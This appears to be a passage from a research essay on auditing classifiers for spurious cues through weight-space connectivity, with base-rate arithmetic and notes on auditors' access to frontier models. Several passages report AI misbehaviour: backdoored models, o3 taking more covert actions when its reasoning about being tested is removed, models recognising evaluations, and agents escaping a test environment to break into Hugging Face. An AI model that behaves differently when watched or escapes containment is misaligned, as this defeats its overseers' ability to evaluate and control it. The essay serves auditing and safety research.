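|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged 70.4 percent of the counterexamples, but only 36.6 percent of the flagged images were counterexamples. This is still useful, because counterexamples make up just 5 percent of the training set. An auditor who looked through the 462 flagged images might notice how many of the birds have the wrong background.

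Kumar also retrained the model so that flagged and unflagged images of each class appeared equally often. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. With the true group labels it reached 85.8 percent, so the flags provided about 82 percent of that improvement.

Memorization may not be the reason for these results. Blurring removes the details of a bird but preserves much of the background. If a waterbird stands on land, the model may switch to "landbird" because the land is still visible. In that case, the test might fail for a cue that blurring destroys, such as a small box, because predictions would change on images whose labels match the cue. Kumar used one dataset, one seed and one blur size, and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions.

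### Does connectivity help when there are counterexamples?

An auditor who knows the cue and has labeled counterexamples can measure how often the candidate model gets them wrong, so testing connectivity would usually add little.

Connectivity could still help if the counterexamples are too few, the model has memorized them, or the auditor has only a small sample of in-distribution data. Juneja and colleagues measured each convexity gap on 512 MNLI examples. If pairs that contradict the strict overlap rule are as rare in that data as in the training set, fewer than a third of such samples would contain any. The gaps still correlated with accuracy on the overlap pairs in HANS. Connectivity can therefore provide some information that direct testing on the same sample could not.

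Only experiments can show whether it adds anything to the full training set. The studies described above do not appear to use loss barriers as a baseline. Ravuru and Srivastava compare UNMASK with simpler ways of finding patterns, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare their direction with one found from labels. Juneja and colleagues compare the convexity gap with other geometric measures, such as sharpness.

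Researchers could test each of the 100 public BERT models on the 128 MNLI counterexamples and see whether its error rate predicts its HANS score better than its position between the clusters does. If adding cluster position to the error rate did not improve the prediction, there would be little reason to compute it for this cue.

### When the cue always matches the label

If every boat in the training data is on water and nothing else is, screening the data cannot show whether "boat" refers to the object or the water, because there are no counterexamples to find. The blur test would still flag some images, but none of them would contradict the cue. UNMASK can exclude a pattern that appears in nearly every example of a class, because it treats such a pattern as part of the class's definition.

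Methods that still work have to get the missing information from somewhere else:

- **The original model's expectations.** Every example in the insecure-code data had the malicious persona, yet the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues could still block it. This depends on the original model finding the combination surprising.
- **The meaning of words.** BEE can filter out "ship" as part of the class and keep "water" as a possible cue. Păduraru and colleagues designed it for data without counterexamples, but it requires a cue that captions can describe.
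- **Edited inputs.** An auditor who suspects a cue can remove it from existing examples, as in UNMASK's last step. This creates the missing out-of-distribution data, so it is an option only when the auditor may run the model on them.
- **Labeled models.** Connectivity can compare the candidate with a reference that someone has already found to ignore the cue, and a trained classifier can do something similar with a larger collection.

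Reconstructing training images from a classifier could also expose a cue that is always present. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) use reconstructions to examine what image classifiers learned from data with planted shortcuts. A person must still recognize that a feature in the reconstruction is spurious.

The table compares the main methods with connectivity. "Cue known?" refers to whether the auditor must specify the cue before using the method.

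| Method | Data needed | Reference models needed | Cue known? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | In-distribution data | Yes, labeled for the cue | Yes | Correlation of 0.67 with HANS overlap accuracy across 100 BERT models; no held-out error rates |
| Fine-tuning directions (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | None to find the direction | Only the original model | No, but someone must interpret the direction | Reduced unwanted behavior in three language-model tasks |
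| Monitoring along fine-tuning directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Normal inputs | Only the original model | No | Caught 93–100% of backdoor uses; not a test of natural cues |
| Correlation between heads (*Weight Space Correlation Analysis*) | Images with metadata labels | No | Yes | Detected an induced link between scanner and body part |
| Concepts near the head's weights (Păduraru and colleagues) | Labeled images and captions | Only a pretrained image-text model | No, but it must appear in the captions | Adding firemen cut peafowl recognition from 100% to 5.3% |
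| Concept circuits (Chen, Li and Peng) | Images to train the transcoder and measure co-activation | No | No | Discovery shown for two classes |
| Classifier on models' outputs (Xu and colleagues) | A small clean dataset | Yes, many clean and backdoored models | No, but the training triggers must be varied | Average AUC of 0.97 for backdoors |
| Classifier on models' weights (Clemens) | None for the candidate | Yes, hundreds of each kind | Yes, to label the models | From near chance to 100% accuracy for backdoors |
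| Final-layer scan (Yu and colleagues) | None | Clean scores for comparison | No | Detected 97.17% of backdoored models |
| Counterexample screening and edits (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Labeled training data with counterexamples | No | No, but a program must be able to detect it | Confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa |
| Blur sensitivity (Kumar) | Labeled training data with counterexamples | No | No | Found 70.4% of counterexamples in one dataset |

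## Could an auditor rely on this when behavioral tests are unavailable?

An auditor could use connectivity to decide which small classifiers to test first, if someone has already tested enough related classifiers. The method is currently of little use for the most capable language models, because comparable reference models may not exist and outside auditors rarely receive the weights.

### Why a test may be missing

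Often nobody has built a diagnostic set. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that shortcuts are hard to see on in-distribution test sets, so people often find them by chance or intuition. Connectivity doesn't help find a cue nobody has thought of, because the references need labels for that cue.

The method could help an auditor check for a known cue when the test data exist but the auditor can't access them. Suppose a hospital tests ten classifiers on its patients' scans, then publishes the models and their scores but not the scans. An auditor could compare a new classifier's weights with those of the ten, provided all eleven came from the same pretrained model.

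A diagnostic set can also stop being informative if the developer trains on similar examples. After training on HANS-like examples, a model may score high on HANS only because it has learned the templates. The auditor could instead compare the model's weights with those of older reference models that have HANS scores, but the extra training might produce a barrier whether or not the model still relies on the heuristic.

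In other cases, there is too little time to build a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A comparison with ten existing BERT references would take about 14 minutes. If the references don't exist, the auditor must train and label them, and labeling usually requires the missing test.

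Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

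Measuring a barrier is safer than such a test, because the averaged networks only process recorded data and have no tools to act with. But someone would still have to find out which references behave dangerously. There is also no evidence that barriers reveal dangerous behavior, which may have nothing to do with a spurious cue.

### Models that recognize a test

Some language models behave differently when they appear to recognize a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes before it answers. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. Apollo Research has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but the result is stronger evidence than a correlation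 would be, because the researchers changed the reasoning directly.

A behavioral test can be nearly useless if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research tested before release. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

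It is less clear how common the problem is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a linear probe can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models it examines, with an AUC above 0.7. But a model can represent this difference without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on whether the model appeared to be observed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

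In principle, interpolation avoids some of this difficulty, because it measures the loss of averaged networks rather than the candidate's own behavior, and it uses in-distribution data, which need not look like a test. However, the evidence of altered behavior comes from large language models, for which references are hardest to find. Labeling those references would also be circular, because it would require tests that the references might recognize too.

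### Do outside auditors receive the weights?

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator who has a model's weights, checkpoints and training data is typically its owner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals and training data of frontier systems as "currently highly limited".

Recent evaluations fit this description. When the research organization METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the model and read its raw reasoning through an API, which does not give access to the weights. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

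In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations would assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to resources including "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, so this may sound like everything interpolation requires, but the terms for each organization seem narrower:

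- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will be able to send queries to intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code and datasets, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.
- **METR** will sample outputs from checkpoints of one large training run, according to OpenAI's description, which appears in a post by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
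- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* do not mention weights.
- **Goodfire**, which specializes in interpreting neural networks, will analyze the models' internals. This is the closest to what an auditor would need, but thezvi notes that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

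Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI had promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the firm Faculty, in September 2026, but said the details of access were still being worked out.

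Wider access might still not be enough for interpolation. Apollo Research's proposed minimum includes raw reasoning, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards and intermediate activations. An auditor could create references by fine-tuning, but would need access to the weights to average those references with the candidate. METR's proposal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is more promising because it includes access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

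The weights could stay on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues discuss interfaces that let evaluators use some internal tools without direct access to the weights. A developer could accept the weights of a reference model, average them with the candidate's in several proportions, and return the loss for each.

The auditor would then have to trust the reported losses. Goyal and colleagues studied a similar problem with small classifiers, in which a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input. A detector given only the predicted class did no better than guessing, but it improved when also given the raw score and hidden layers. An auditor who received only 11 losses might have just as little chance of noticing a substitution.

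For now, the people most able to use the method are developers' own staff, auditors of openly released models, and auditors whose clients hand over a small classifier.

### A small classifier and a frontier model

Access is only one requirement. The table compares a BERT classifier, fine-tuned on MNLI from the same weights as the 100 public models, with a single frontier language model.

| Requirement | BERT classifier | Frontier language model |
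|---|---|---|
| Compatible references | 100 public siblings | Perhaps only checkpoints and variants that the developer holds |
| Known labels | Public HANS scores | Would need behavioral tests, which the models may recognize |
| In-distribution data | MNLI | A mixture of text and several later stages of training, each with its own measure of success |
| Computing power | Minutes per comparison | Many runs of a very large model, and far more to train new references |
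| A cue named in advance | Word overlap | Often a broad concern, such as deception, with no known cue |

Goyal and colleagues faced the same difference in scale in their work on audits. To build a detector that estimates how differently a classifier treats two groups, they trained 1,650 classifiers, each with fewer than a thousand weights. They could not do this for language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, so they trained a separate lie detector for each of four existing models, using that model's replies as examples. This alternative isn't available for a detector based on barriers, which works by comparing the candidate with other models.

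A frontier developer could use earlier checkpoints of the same model as references. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses risks that arise earlier. Lubana and colleagues found that a barrier between an image classifier and its earlier version accompanied a change in how the classifier used the cue. If this also held for language models, a barrier between two checkpoints could help a developer decide which stage of training to examine. It would not identify what had changed, and so much changes during language model training that the barrier might have nothing to do with the suspected cue.

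### How many alarms would be correct?

Even for small classifiers, the value of an alarm depends on how common the problem is. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 sibling models and 12 percent of them rely heavily on a cue, the same as the share of MNLI models in the smaller cluster. No study appears to have measured the detector's error rate, so suppose also that it correctly classifies 90 percent of the models that rely heavily on the cue and 90 percent of those that don't.

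| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on the cue | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Does not | 88 | 792 | 880 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

(0.12 × 0.90) / (0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.10) = 108/196 ≈ 55 percent

The detector catches most of the cue-reliant models, but it also flags 10 percent of the others, which are so much more numerous that false alarms are almost as common as correct ones. If only 2 percent of the models relied on the cue, 16 percent of the alarms would be correct, and if half of them did, 90 percent would be correct. With the original 12 percent of models relying on the cue and a detector that is right only 70 percent of the time, 24 percent of the alarms would be correct.

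Overall accuracy can hide this problem. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 88 percent of these models correctly, nearly as many as the real detector does, but it would miss every model that relies on spurious cues.

An auditor may not know the base rate of reliance on a natural cue. The auditor could estimate it by testing a random sample of the models, but has to guess if no test is available. An estimate from another developer's reference models may be wrong, because different training data or settings could make reliance on the cue more or less common.

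### What the result could justify

An alarm would justify further tests. In the example, about one in two flagged models relies heavily on the cue, compared with about one in eight of all models. If the auditor followed each alarm with an independent test that was also right 90 percent of the time, about 92 percent of the models flagged by both would rely heavily on the cue. Repeating the interpolation with new references would add less, because both measurements could be wrong for the same reason.

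A developer could also use the result to choose among training runs. Choosing an unflagged run would lower the chance of heavy reliance from 12 percent to about 1.5 percent (12/804). A false alarm would do little harm if other runs were just as good on ordinary data. But the developer might discard an unusually good model, as could have happened with the isolated CoLA model.

The same 1.5 percent would not justify certifying a model. That figure depends on assumed error rates and covers only the named cue. A model may also raise no alarm merely because it relies on the cue less than its siblings do. Models in the larger MNLI cluster would pass such a check even though they fail most of the overlap pairs.

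When 45 percent of alarms are false, an alarm alone would not justify rejecting a model that has no substitute or accusing its developer of negligence. Barriers are weaker evidence when the developer has a motive to influence the result, because a developer can optimize them during training, as connectivity-based fine-tuning does.

### Is it useful for screening?

The method can be less reliable for screening than for certification, because a later test can correct a false alarm. If labeled siblings already exist, the auditor can check a new model in minutes without collecting out-of-distribution data. Even a signal as imperfect as the one in the BERT models could help an auditor decide where to spend a limited testing budget.

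Behavioral tests also have limits. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings tested. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The result supports giving auditors more than query access, but it is not evidence for using barriers in particular.

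The strongest practical objection is that an auditor will rarely have labeled reference models but no behavioral test for the candidate. The test that produced the labels is often still available, as HANS is, and the auditor can run it on the candidate. If no such test exists, the references will usually have no labels either. The auditor may have labels but no access to the test because its data are private, but the owner of the data might agree to test the candidate directly.

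A detector may also fail on models unlike those used to build it. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, two of them did no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the original kind of lie. A barrier threshold that works for one pretrained model or cue could fail similarly on another, and the lack of clear clusters among the RoBERTa models is a specific reason to expect this.

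Lee and colleagues propose that methods for evaluating models from the inside should produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of interpretability methods fully meets all three standards. Connectivity does well on falsifiability, since an auditor can check its result against a diagnostic set. It does worse on reproducibility, because the clusters faded when Juneja and colleagues changed the pretrained model or trained the head first. Its predictions for individual models have not been tested.

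A screen could also do harm if people assumed that unflagged models had passed and stopped looking for other problems. An auditor can reduce this risk by testing some unflagged models, which would also show how often the detector misses the cue.

Whether to use the method depends largely on how many models the auditor has. An auditor with 50 sibling models and enough money to test five would find an average of 0.6 cue-reliant models by choosing at random, given the 12 percent base rate. Choosing from the flagged models would raise that to about 2.8, if the detector were as accurate as assumed. An auditor with a single model and no labeled siblings would do better to spend the money on building a behavioral test.
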